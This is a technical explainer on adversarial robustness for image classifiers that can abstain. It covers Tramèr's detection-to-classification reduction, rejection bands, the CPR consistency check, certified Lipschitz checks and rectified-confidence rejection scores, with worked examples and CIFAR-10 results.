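The standard robust error of g at radius ε/2 is at most the robust error with detection of f at radius ε. To see why, let x be a clean input on which f makes no error, and let z be within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 can't fail, because x is within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. Since f never accepts and misclassifies a point that close to x, g classifies z correctly.

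Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect up to a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct half as many by picking the nearest valid message.

### Extending the reduction to the stratified risk

When α is above 0, f must answer correctly throughout the inner radius, so g can search a smaller area and still succeed for larger perturbations. Let g search only within (1 − α)ε/2 of z. As before, let x be a clean input on which f makes no error, but now let z be anywhere within (1 + α)ε/2 of x.

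If z is within αε of x, then f accepts it and gives the right answer. Otherwise, take the point on the line from x to z that is αε from x. It is on the edge of the inner ball, so f accepts it, and its distance from z is at most

(1 + α)ε/2 − αε = (1 − α)ε/2

so the search succeeds. Any accepted point that it finds is at most (1 − α)ε/2 + (1 + α)ε/2 = ε from x, and f must therefore have labelled it correctly. It follows that

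the standard robust error of g at radius (1 + α)ε/2 ≤ R(f, α)

Labelling z by its nearest accepted point leads to the same limit. If z is at distance r from x, the nearest accepted point is within 2r − αε of x, which is at most ε when r ≤ (1 + α)ε/2. The fixed search radius avoids the problem that a nearest accepted point may not exist.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues, with δ = (1 − α)/2, gives the opposite inequality at the same radius. Together, the two inequalities show that the lowest achievable stratified risk equals the lowest achievable standard robust error at the average of the two radii. This ignores how much computation the classifiers need. With ε = 8/255, the average is 4/255 when α = 0 and 4.4/255 when α = 0.1. Requiring correct answers within an inner radius of 0.8/255 is therefore only as demanding as enlarging the adversary's radius by 0.4/255 in the standard problem.

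### Checking published claims

The reduction gives a quick test of whether a result is plausible. If a detector reaches 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it can be used to build a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, though a very slow one. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. For example, Miller and colleagues had reported results in 2019 that amount to at least 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10, for perturbations up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for perturbations up to 1.45, while the best known figure for that size was 30%. The most likely explanation is weak testing, since most of the 12 teams had used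 only standard attacks, not attacks designed to get past their particular detector.

The extended reduction implies that the right comparison for a stratified claim is the best known robust accuracy at the average of the two radii.

The test works less well for certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation can succeed, because slow computation clearly helps them. In principle, a program could check every point in the ball. Even so, the robust accuracy of one certified classifier on CIFAR-10 closely matches that of a certified detector at twice the radius. The classifier had 39% at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both radii were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

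### Computing power and training data

The equivalence would matter less in practice if slow classifiers could be much more robust than fast ones. The classifier g has to search a ball for an accepted point whenever f rejects, and nobody can do this exactly for a deep network. Tramèr argues that the lack of data limits robustness more than the lack of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the failures occur on new images. But he admits that nobody knows whether extra computation could help. The reduction also doesn't transfer results about problems where robust classifiers exist but are hard to compute.

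The reduction needs no extra training data because g uses f unchanged. So if researchers could train a good detector from few examples, the same examples would also give them a good classifier at half the radius.

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) study how many training examples are enough for learning with rejection. They measure the complexity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the VC dimension of a related family. The number in the known guarantee for robust learning without rejection also grows exponentially. Both numbers are upper limits, so fewer examples may be enough.

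The guarantee improves if the learner also sees the unlabelled test inputs, including any that an adversary has altered, before labelling them. Palumbo and colleagues combined this with a rejection band of ε/3, and the number of examples needed then grows only linearly. Their theorem assumes that some classifier in the family has no robust error at radius 2ε/3, whereas the corresponding theorem without rejection assumes this at 2ε. However, their procedure may not find any classifier that meets its conditions, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

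They also built a practical version, which reached 73.9% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They checked this against the 79% limit from Tramèr's reduction and found it plausible. The check is looser here because Tramèr's proof is for a fixed detector, and their detector retrains on the test inputs.

### Total loss from distances to the boundary

The equivalence applies to one α at a time, but the total robust loss depends on the whole curve, and a single δ has to serve for all of it. Chen and colleagues worked out the total loss of f_δ from the distances between clean inputs and the boundary. Suppose that f* makes no errors on clean inputs, and let p(r) be the density of inputs at distance r from its boundary. For δ up to 1/2, the total loss is A + B, where

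A = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to (1 − δ)ε

B = ∫ ℓ(r − δε) p(r) dr, for r from (1 − δ)ε to (1 + δ)ε

A covers the inputs that the adversary can push across the band, each of which has a loss of 1. B covers the inputs that it can push into the band but not across. An input at distance r enters the band after a change of r − δε, so its loss is ℓ(r − δε). Inputs further away have no loss. The total loss of f* is the share of inputs within ε of the boundary.

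For a worked example, spread the inputs evenly along a number line from −2ε to 2ε, with label −1 below zero and +1 above. Let f* change its answer at zero. The distances to the boundary are then uniform between 0 and 2ε, and f* has a total loss of 0.5. With the linear ramp ℓ(r) = 1 − r/ε, A is (1 − δ)/2 and B is δ², so

total loss of f_δ = 0.5 − δ/2 + δ²

The gain from rejection is δ/2 − δ². It is largest at δ = 1/4, where the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4375, and it falls back to zero at δ = 1/2. With δ = 1/4, the risk R(f_δ, α) is 0.375 for every α up to 0.5. It then rises steadily, passing the base classifier's risk of 0.5 at α = 0.75 and reaching 0.625 at α = 1.

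No other rejection rule can do much better in this example. At a radius r up to ε, every classifier has a standard robust error of at least r/(2ε), because each positive input below 2r can be paired with a negative input exactly 2r away, and the point halfway between them can't have both labels. By the extended reduction, R(f, α) is at least (1 + α)/4 for every classifier, which averages to 0.375 over α. The gain from rejection is therefore at most 0.125, and the simple band achieves at least half of the possible gain.

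The best band is wider when the rejection loss falls faster. In the same example, the best choices for the ramp loss (1 − r/ε)^t are as follows.

| Exponent t | Best δ | Total loss | R(f_δ, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.382 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.332 | 0.710 |

The band prevents mistakes on a share δ/2 of the inputs but lets the adversary force rejections on a share δ. If every rejection has the same cost c, the gain is therefore δ(1/2 − c), which is positive only when c is below 1/2, half the cost of a mistake. The clinic whose referrals cost a fifth as much as a wrong diagnosis would benefit, but an app store might not if its attackers want to fill the review queue.

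The same threshold applies well beyond this example. If the band is narrow, and both p and ℓ are continuous near ε, the formula gives a gain of roughly

δε × p(ε) × (1 − 2ℓ(ε))

So as long as some inputs lie about ε from the boundary, a narrow rejection band lowers the total loss if the loss for rejecting the largest perturbations is less than half the loss for a mistake. A ramp loss always meets this condition because it falls to zero at ε.

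The formula assumes that the regions on either side of the boundary are thick. An adversary can get a wrong answer accepted only if there is a point beyond the boundary where everything within δε has the same wrong class. If the wrong class occupies a strip narrower than 2δε, f_δ rejects everything in the strip. The adversary can then cause only a rejection there, and the formula overstates the loss. A boundary that weaves between the training points, like the one in Laidlaw and Feizi's toy dataset, may create many such strips.

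## Adding a consistency check to a trained model

A deep network with a rejection band needs an approximate test of whether an input lies near the decision boundary. In 2019 Laidlaw and Feizi ran an attack on every input at prediction time. If the attack changes the base classifier's prediction without moving the input further than the width of the band, the classifier abstains. In 2023 Chen and colleagues developed this rule into a full defence called consistent-prediction-based rejection (CPR). They tested it on three image collections and designed attacks aimed at the check itself. CPR needs no retraining, so developers can add it to any classifier whose gradients they can compute.

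### The procedure

CPR has three settings: the consistency radius ρ (the width δε of the band), the number of search steps m, and the step size η. Given an input x, which an adversary may already have altered, CPR works as follows.

1. Compute the base classifier's answer for x, and call this class c.
2. Start a search at x.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class c, which rises as the probability of c falls. Move every pixel value by η in the direction that raises the loss, and cut any total change larger than ρ back to ρ.
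4. Repeat step 3 until it has run m times.
5. Compute the base classifier's answer at the final point. If it is still c, accept x and output c. Otherwise, reject x.

This is the PGD search from adversarial training with two changes. CPR lowers the probability of the predicted class rather than the true class, which is unknown at prediction time. It also starts from x rather than from a random perturbation of x, so the same input always gets the same response.

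The check tests whether an answer is stable, which is only indirect evidence that it is right. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that misclassified inputs, including adversarial examples, lie much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. But an adversary who knows about the check can look for a point deeper inside the wrong class.

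### A linear example

Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂. It answers A if s is above 0 and B otherwise, and assigns A probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let ρ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and m = 3. Each step to make A less likely lowers x₁ by 0.05 and raises x₂ by 0.05, which reduces s by 0.15.

| | First input | Score | Second input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
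| Start | (0.60, 0.70) | 0.50 | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.20 |
| After step 1 | (0.55, 0.75) | 0.35 | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.05 |
| After step 2 | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.20 | (0.30, 0.70) | −0.10 |
| After step 3 | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.20 | (0.30, 0.70) | −0.10 |
| Response | accept, answer A | | reject | |

The third step has no effect because it would bring the total change to 0.15, and the projection cuts it back to 0.1.

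An input's distance to the boundary is |s|/3 here, which is 0.167 for the first input and 0.067 for the second. The gradient of a linear score points the same way everywhere, so the search always finds the worst point within ρ. CPR therefore rejects exactly the inputs within 0.1 of the boundary.

The check raises the perturbation an adversary needs to get a wrong answer accepted on the first input from 0.167 to more than 0.267. But a perturbation of only 0.067 is now enough to get the input rejected.

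### The base classifier and the settings

Chen and colleagues used base classifiers trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES. CPR can also be applied to an undefended network, but such a network has a decision boundary very close to almost every image, so CPR would reject almost all of them at any useful ρ.

They chose ρ using 1,000 labelled validation images. A larger ρ rejects more images, and they set it to reject about 1% of the images that the base classifier labels correctly on MNIST, and about 5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number digits from Google Street View). They also chose m on the validation images, but kept η fixed. The settings and the resulting rejections of clean test images, for the base classifiers with plain adversarial training, are as follows.

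| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency radius ρ | 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Steps m | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size η | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| δ = ρ/ε | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Clean images rejected | 2.0% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Correctly classified images rejected | 1.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Misclassified images rejected | 67% | 48% | 35% |

The last two rows follow from the published accuracies with and without the check. On every dataset, CPR rejects a much larger share of the mistakes than of the correct answers. But on CIFAR-10 it still accepts about two thirds of the base classifier's mistakes on clean images, because those wrong answers are stable within ρ.

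The steps must be large enough for the search to reach the edge of the permitted region. Ten steps of 0.001 can move a colour value by 0.01, nearly twice the ρ used for CIFAR-10. The MNIST settings allow a total movement of exactly twice the ρ used for MNIST.

### Why the band is narrow

On CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.0055 is about 1.4/255, far below the 4/255 that gives the best bound for α = 0 in the theorem on rejection bands. Even with an exact search, the narrower band would only guarantee that the risk is at most the base classifier's standard robust error at 6.6/255, rather than its error at 4/255. However, the 6.6/255 guarantee holds for every α up to 0.65.

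Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments show that a wider band makes a classifier abstain on more clean images. Their base classifier labelled 77.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a band of 4/255, it labelled only 62.9% correctly and abstained on 30.1%. With a band of 8/255, it abstained on 47.7%. Digits are easier to separate, and the MNIST classifier abstained on 2.6% of clean images with a band of 0.1 and 7.7% with a band of 0.3.

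The stratified risk doesn't discourage these rejections much. Suppose a clean image is 3/255 from the boundary and ε = 8/255. With a band of 4/255, the classifier rejects the image, which counts as an error under R(f, 0). With a band of 1.4/255, the classifier answers on the clean image, but an adversary can usually push it across the band and get a wrong answer, so it counts as an error anyway. A user who mostly receives unaltered images would still see a large difference, because the classifier answers on such images only with the narrower band. A developer therefore needs a separate limit on clean rejections.

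When Chen and colleagues varied the settings, a larger ρ improved robust accuracy at α = 0, but lowered it at large α and made the classifier reject more clean images. More search steps also helped at α = 0 and sometimes hurt at large α, because a longer search finds more changes of class and so the classifier rejects more inputs. The gains from adding steps soon became small, and ten steps were usually enough.

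They found that a wide range of settings gave good results. But for CIFAR-10 they tried values of ρ only from 0.004 to 0.006, or about 1.0/255 to 1.5/255, so the tuning did not cover values near 4/255. Even with ρ in this narrow range, the check raised robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 from 47.6% to 56.7% for the base classifier with plain adversarial training. At large α, the same classifier did better without the check, as the theory predicts.

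### The cost of each prediction

CPR's search takes m forward and m backward passes through the network, and computing the two answers takes two more forward passes. With m = 10, that is 12 forward and 10 backward passes. A backward pass that computes only the gradient for the image takes roughly as long as a forward pass, so each prediction takes about 22 times as long as it would without CPR, or about 42 times as long with the MNIST setting of m = 20.

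A network that needs 5 milliseconds per image would then need about 110. A car whose camera takes 30 pictures a second gets a new one every 33 milliseconds, so it could not check every picture in time without faster hardware. Stopping the search as soon as the class changes would save time only on rejected inputs, and most inputs are accepted. Laidlaw and Feizi saw this slowdown as one of the main drawbacks of their rule, and went on to train a network that outputs "abstain" directly.

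### How the check fails

A PGD search may miss a nearby point with a different class, so it can prove that the boundary is near but not that it is far away. CPR can therefore accept inputs that the exact rule would reject, but it never rejects inputs that the exact rule would accept. Only the theorem's limit on rejections still holds.

CPR can miss points because its search is too short. In the linear example, a single step lowers the second input's score only to 0.05, so CPR with m = 1 would accept it. In a deep network, the gradient also changes direction from place to place, so even a long search may follow it to the wrong part of the permitted region. An adversary with a copy of the model can exploit these misses. CPR involves no randomness, so the adversary can run the check privately and try perturbations until a wrong answer passes. Developers can look for this weakness by searching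 again around accepted inputs, with more steps and several random starts, and counting the class changes that CPR missed.

A failure that is harder to notice occurs when the base classifier's gradients are useless. Multiplying the score in the linear example by 1,000 leaves the boundary and every answer unchanged, but the second input's score becomes 200, and its probability of A is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then 0, the search never moves, and CPR accepts an input only 0.067 from the boundary. Researchers call this gradient masking. One symptom is a clean rejection rate that stays near zero however large ρ becomes, which a developer who tunes ρ by that rate could easily mistake for robustness.

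Laidlaw and Feizi reduced gradient masking by changing the network's activation function, the function each neuron applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has a sharp corner at zero. They used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and found that it was just as accurate and less prone to masking.

A ρ that is too large is easier to detect than one that is too small, because the classifier then rejects many clean validation images. But the 5% target holds only for images like those in the validation set. Fog or a worn lens may bring images closer to the boundary, which would raise the rejection rate even without an attack.

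### Checks that come with a proof

A certified check accepts an input only if it can prove that the answer is the same everywhere within ρ. One way to do this is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. In the linear example, s changes by at most 3 for each unit of distance, so the answer can't change within ρ if |s| is above 3ρ = 0.3. This check needs no search, and it accepts the first input, which has a score of 0.5, and rejects the second, which has a score of 0.2.

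Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, and let Kᵢ be an upper limit on how much that score can change per unit of distance, known as a Lipschitz bound. If j is the class with the highest score, the network accepts the input only if

yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ρ for every other class i

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls and a rival score rises as fast as possible. A program computes the limits by working out how much each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and multiplying these factors. It does this once after training, so the check adds almost no computation to each prediction.

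The product is usually far too high to be useful. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was above ten million, so no realistic gap between scores would pass. Leino and colleagues therefore trained networks with "reject" as an extra class that is never the right answer, which penalizes a network whenever it can't certify a training image. This brought the product down to 15.8. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images then took 0.4 seconds.

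The proof requires a less accurate network, which labelled 77.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. It could certify the correct answer for only 58.4%, within a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, in Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Used as a run-time check, it would therefore reject about a quarter of the clean images that it labels correctly, whereas CPR rejects about 5%. Some of these rejections are probably unnecessary, since PGD attacks failed on 69.2% of the images.

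The certified radius, 0.14, is also smaller than CPR's. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 0.0055 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.30, more than twice as large. Leino and colleagues note that their limit is even looser for the ℓ∞ distance, for which other certification methods work better.

In return, a certified check with ρ = ε/2 makes one part of the stratified risk easy to measure. A classifier with this check can't accept two inputs within ε of each other and assign them different classes, because the point halfway between them would need both classes. If it labels a clean input correctly, it must either reject or correctly label every point within ε of that input. R(f, 0) is then the share of clean inputs that the classifier rejects or misclassifies, and no attack is needed to measure it. For the network above, R(f, 0) is 41.6% at an outer radius of 72/255 in Euclidean distance.

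With a smaller ρ, the check can still certify an answer that an attack has made wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, points out that a certificate measures distance from the input the model receives, which may already be adversarial. If an adversary has moved an image far enough into the wrong class, the check will correctly certify that the wrong answer is stable.

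Randomized smoothing, a statistical alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an input, returns the most common class, and abstains if the vote is too close. In Leino and colleagues' comparison, it certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images but took more than ten hours to run on the test set. Its guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect private data, reports the abstentions because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. But in its tests of actual attacks, it makes the classifier always answer, since an attack could otherwise fail merely because the classifier abstained.

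Certification at prediction time covers each input as it arrives, whereas a robustness figure from a test set may not apply to different data. However, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns that an adversary can craft inputs that the system will consistently refuse, forcing it to use its fallback. A certified check is especially exposed to this attack if it already rejects many clean inputs.

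A correct proof doesn't guarantee robustness if the program that applies it has errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several errors in Leino and colleagues' code. One made the Lipschitz bounds far too small for networks with very small weights in some layers. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network to trigger this error. The program reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

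The program also estimated each layer's stretch factor with a method that approaches the true value from below, so the result might not be an upper limit. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches from above, and used a program verifier to prove that their code meets its specification. Their certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per answer, regardless of network size, after hours of preparation for CIFAR-10. It handles only simple networks, and the proof does not cover some rounding errors. On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 57.7% of clean images correctly and certified the right answer for 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, while the best unverified certifier reached 78.1%.

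## Training a rejection score by rectifying confidence

On CIFAR-10, CPR makes each prediction take about 22 times as long. A network that computes a rejection score in the same pass as its answer avoids nearly all of that extra computation. Confidence is one such score, but an attacker can raise it. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, multiply confidence by a learned correction factor. They prove that an accurate enough factor would separate right answers from wrong ones, but in their experiments the corrected score improved on plain confidence by only about one percentage point.

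### The probability of the true class

Let q be the network's confidence and t the probability it gives to the true class. When the network's answer is right, t equals q. If it wrongly gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", then q is 0.7 and t is 0.2. An overconfident mistake has a high q but a low t.

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed t, the probability the model gives to the true class, as a better measure of confidence. If t is above 1/2, the answer must be right, because no other class can have as high a probability. With K classes, the answer must be wrong if t is below 1/K, because the top class always has a probability of at least 1/K. Between these values, a wrong answer can have a higher t than a right one. With ten classes, for example, a right answer may have t = 0.40,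 while a wrong answer with a top probability of 0.45 has t = 0.42.

Pang and colleagues remove the overlap by first rejecting every input whose confidence is 1/2 or less. Their lemma states that among the remaining inputs, t is above 1/2 exactly when the answer is right. The proof takes two lines:

- If the answer is right, t = q, which is above 1/2.
- If the answer is wrong, the true class and the predicted class share a total probability of at most 1, so t ≤ 1 − q, which is below 1/2.

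The lemma makes no assumption about the cause of a mistake, so it covers adversarial perturbations, fog and ordinary errors alike.

Nobody can compute t without the label, but Pang and colleagues measured how useful it would be, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the right answers, then measured accuracy on the accepted answers. Under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, this accuracy was 53.58% without rejection, 57.23% with a confidence threshold and 88.75% with a threshold on t. Accuracy with t was still below 100% because many right answers had a probability below 1/2, so accepting 95% of the right answers required a threshold below 1/2, where right and wrong answers overlap.

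### Learning to estimate it

Corbière and colleagues trained a small network, ConfidNet, to predict t from a finished classifier's features. On CIFAR-10 with no adversary, thresholds that accepted 95% of right answers also accepted 47.50% of mistakes when applied to confidence, and 44.94% when applied to ConfidNet's score.

A classifier makes few mistakes on its own training images, so ConfidNet had few to learn from. Training ConfidNet on held-out images instead made the results worse in five of six settings. Corbière and colleagues suggested that adversarial training might supply more mistakes, and Pang and colleagues' method does use mistakes from adversarial training.

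Their score is the rectified confidence, r = q × A(x), where A(x) is a learned factor between 0 and 1. Training pushes r towards t by minimising the binary cross-entropy

−t log r − (1 − t) log(1 − r)

Its derivative with respect to r is zero at r = t, so the ideal factor is A* = t/q. A* is 1 when the network's answer is right and below 1 when it is wrong. For the dog that the network calls a cat, A* is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the ideal rectified confidence is 0.2.

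Corbière and colleagues had also tried the ratio t/q as a direct training target. They expected it to be harder to learn because the target is exactly 1 for every right answer. It did slightly worse than t on CIFAR-10 but slightly better on a street-scene dataset, where each pixel counts as an example and there are many mistakes. Pang and colleagues fit the product to t, so the factor only has to correct the confidence the network already computes.

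When inputs with the same features have different labels, no function of those features can match t every time, and the best r is the average of t. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and these are the true probabilities. The average of t is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With two classes and accurate probabilities, this average always ranks inputs in the same order as confidence, so the factor adds nothing. The factor can help only where errors in the network's probabilities can be detected from the features. Pang and colleagues found that the confidence of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 already matched its accuracy well on CIFAR-10, which may leave the factor little to correct.

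### Two heads on one network

The classifier and the factor share the main body of the network, which turns an image into 512 numbers. One head converts these into class probabilities. The other computes the factor A using two layers, with 256 outputs and one output, and a final sigmoid that keeps A between 0 and 1. The extra head increases the size of a saved ResNet-18 from 44.74 to 45.27 megabytes, and a pass over the training data takes about 320 seconds instead of 316.

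The two heads learn together during adversarial training:

min over θ and φ of E[ classification loss at x* + λ × binary cross-entropy between r and t at x* ]

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the classifier and the second head, and x* is the perturbed image that PGD finds against the classifier. Pang and colleagues set λ to 1 without tuning it. PGD doesn't normally target the second head, though they note that it could. The same scheme works with TRADES.

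Plain gradient descent on this objective would cause two problems. First, the network could lower the rejection loss by changing the target t instead of improving r, which would bias the class probabilities. Pang and colleagues therefore treat t as a constant when they compute the gradient of the rejection loss.

Second, the network could concentrate on examples that it already classifies correctly. To prevent this, the rejection loss also treats q as fixed inside the product when the answer is right, so only A receives a gradient from it. When the answer is wrong, the gradient passes through q, so if r is too high, training lowers both A and the confidence in the wrong class. The rejection loss can thus improve plain confidence too.

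### The separation theorem

The lemma uses t, which is unavailable at prediction time. The theorem replaces it with r and allows for some error in A. Let ξ be a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Pang and colleagues call A accurate to within ξ at an input if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A differs from A* by at most ξ/2.
- The ratio A/A* lies between (2 − ξ)/2 and 2/(2 − ξ).

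By the theorem, if A is accurate to within ξ at an input and the confidence there exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), then r is above 1/2 when the answer is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong.

For a right answer, A* = 1, and either condition gives A ≥ (2 − ξ)/2. Multiplying by the confidence gives

r > 1/(2 − ξ) × (2 − ξ)/2 = 1/2

For a wrong answer, A* = t/q and t ≤ 1 − q. Under the first condition,

r ≤ q(t/q + ξ/2) = t + qξ/2 ≤ 1 − q(2 − ξ)/2 < 1/2

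The last step holds because q exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), which makes q(2 − ξ)/2 greater than 1/2. Under the second condition, r is at most t × 2/(2 − ξ), and so

r < 2(1 − ξ)/(2 − ξ)² ≤ 1/2

because (2 − ξ)² = 4(1 − ξ) + ξ². This completes the proof. With ξ = 0, the confidence threshold is 1/2 and the theorem reduces to the lemma. As ξ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 1 and almost no input qualifies.

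For ξ = 0.1, the threshold is 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and the first condition allows A to be off by 0.05. The following inputs have the worst error allowed, and the wrong answers also have the highest possible t.

| Answer | Confidence q | True-class probability t | Ideal A* | Actual A | Rectified r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.504 |
| Wrong | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.887 | 0.937 | 0.497 |
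| Right | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.485 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.961 | 1 | 0.510 |

At a confidence of 0.53, the right answer scores just above 1/2 and the wrong one just below. At 0.51, which is under the threshold, the same rule would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

### How much the theorem covers

A system can't check ξ at prediction time, because A* depends on the label. Pang and colleagues reply that the guarantee still applies across a population. If the system rejects every input with confidence of γ or less, the theorem covers every remaining input where A is accurate to within some ξ below 2 − 1/γ. With γ = 0.8, ξ must be below 0.75, so A may be off by nearly 0.375. But the system can't identify the covered inputs, so it can't certify any particular answer.

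The accuracy condition also assumes most of what a developer would want to prove. Suppose a wrong answer has confidence 0.8. The true class then has probability at most 0.2, so A* is at most 0.25. Rectified confidence is below 1/2 exactly when A is below 0.625, and the condition gives A < 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. In this worst case, assuming that A is accurate enough is the same as assuming that r is on the correct side of 1/2.

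Pang and colleagues say that the theorem prevents an adversary from fooling the predicted class and the rectified confidence together, but this is true only at points where A is accurate. An adversary can look for points where it isn't. If A is 0.9 on that wrong answer, r is 0.72 and the system accepts the mistake.

They acknowledge that at most about half of the adversarial points qualified in their test. The share depends on the temperature, a number by which the network divides its scores before converting them into probabilities. Lowering it moves every probability towards 0 or 1 without changing the predicted class. At the normal temperature of 1, 2,715 right answers and 42 wrong ones qualified out of 10,000 perturbed test images. The network misclassified about 4,600 of the images, so the theorem covered fewer than 1% of its mistakes. At a temperature of 1/16, 2,777 right answers and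 2,346 wrong ones qualified, about half of each.

Lower temperatures also make the factor harder to learn. As the temperature falls towards zero, confidence approaches 1 for every input and A* becomes either 1 or 0. The second head then has to predict whether each answer is right, and confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Pang and colleagues varied the temperature in the rejection loss during training, accuracy on accepted images under attack rose from 58.39% at the normal temperature to 61.12% at 1/8, then fell to 55.15% at 1/16.

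### Estimating the difficulty by counting classes

Pang and colleagues also try to estimate how hard it is to learn an accurate factor. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width ξ/2. If a classifier picks the interval that contains A*, any value in that interval is accurate to within ξ. For ξ = 0.1 there are 20 intervals, so learning the factor becomes a 20-class problem. A model that gets 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, might get 70% on CIFAR-100, which has 100, so they expect an accurate factor on about 70% to 90% of test images.

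The conversion to 20 classes is sound, but the forecast is only a heuristic, because the number of classes is a poor guide to difficulty when the classes differ so much. Every correct answer falls in the top interval, but the position of a wrong answer depends on the true label, which the network failed to identify.

Deciding whether an answer is right involves only two classes, so by this reasoning it should be easier than classifying CIFAR-10 images. But Tramèr's reduction shows that a detector that could do so reliably under attack would also give a robust classifier at half the radius. For a factor that stays accurate under attack, Pang and colleagues instead suggest using the performance of certified classifiers as a guide, which would give a much less optimistic forecast.

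### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The test attack used 100 steps and 10 random restarts, and targeted only the classifier. The system used only r to decide what to reject, without the confidence threshold that the theorem also requires. Pang and colleagues did this to compare methods fairly, and they note that the two-threshold rule makes it hard to control how many correct predictions the system rejects. The table gives percentage accuracy on accepted images, with thresholds that accept 95% of correct predictions.

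| Training and rejection score | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Euclidean, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence | 86.52 | 57.30 | 34.77 | 69.10 |
| Adversarial training, rectified | 86.91 | 58.21 | 35.32 | 70.24 |
| TRADES, confidence | 86.07 | 57.62 | 37.55 | 67.88 |
| TRADES, rectified | 86.47 | 58.52 | 38.06 | 68.97 |

The gains are consistent but small. Under attack, these networks get roughly 54 of every 100 answers right. At that rate, a threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers and gives 57.30% accuracy rejects about 8 of the 46 wrong answers, and one that gives 58.21% rejects about 9. The true-class probability would reject about 40 of them.

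The result was similar for images corrupted without an adversary. Rectified confidence raised the TRADES network's average accuracy from 74.4% to 75.2% across the ten kinds of corruption in the published comparison, which included fog, frost and motion blur.

Part of the gain may come from the training rather than the score. When Pang and colleagues fitted A alone to t, without multiplying by confidence, accuracy on accepted images under a ten-step attack was 56.97%. Fitting confidence alone gave 57.42%, and fitting the product gave 58.39%. The network trained with the product appears to have reached 58.49% when it rejected on confidence alone. If so, the second head was useful during training, when its loss could lower confidence in wrong answers, but a developer could discard it afterwards without losing accuracy.

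Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 48.62% without rejection to 84.32% with it. This figure is misleading because AutoAttack returns a perturbed image only when it fools the classifier, and otherwise returns the clean one. All the correct predictions were therefore on clean images, where confidence tends to be higher. AutoAttack also stops once the class changes, without optimizing for high confidence in the wrong class. An attack designed to evade the rejection score is a much harder test.

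### Attacks on the classifier and the score together

Pang and colleagues designed five attacks to produce a wrong answer with a high rejection score. One maximised the classification loss plus η times log r, where a larger η puts more weight on avoiding rejection. Others raised the confidence directly or tried each wrong class in turn. Each attack ran for 500 steps with 10 restarts, at several values of η.

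These attacks were stronger. With plain confidence as the score, accuracy on accepted images was 56.73% against attacks based on the classification loss, 54.91% against attacks that raised confidence, and 52.19% when the attack also tried every wrong class. Pang and colleagues report that rectified confidence did better than plain confidence against all five attacks.

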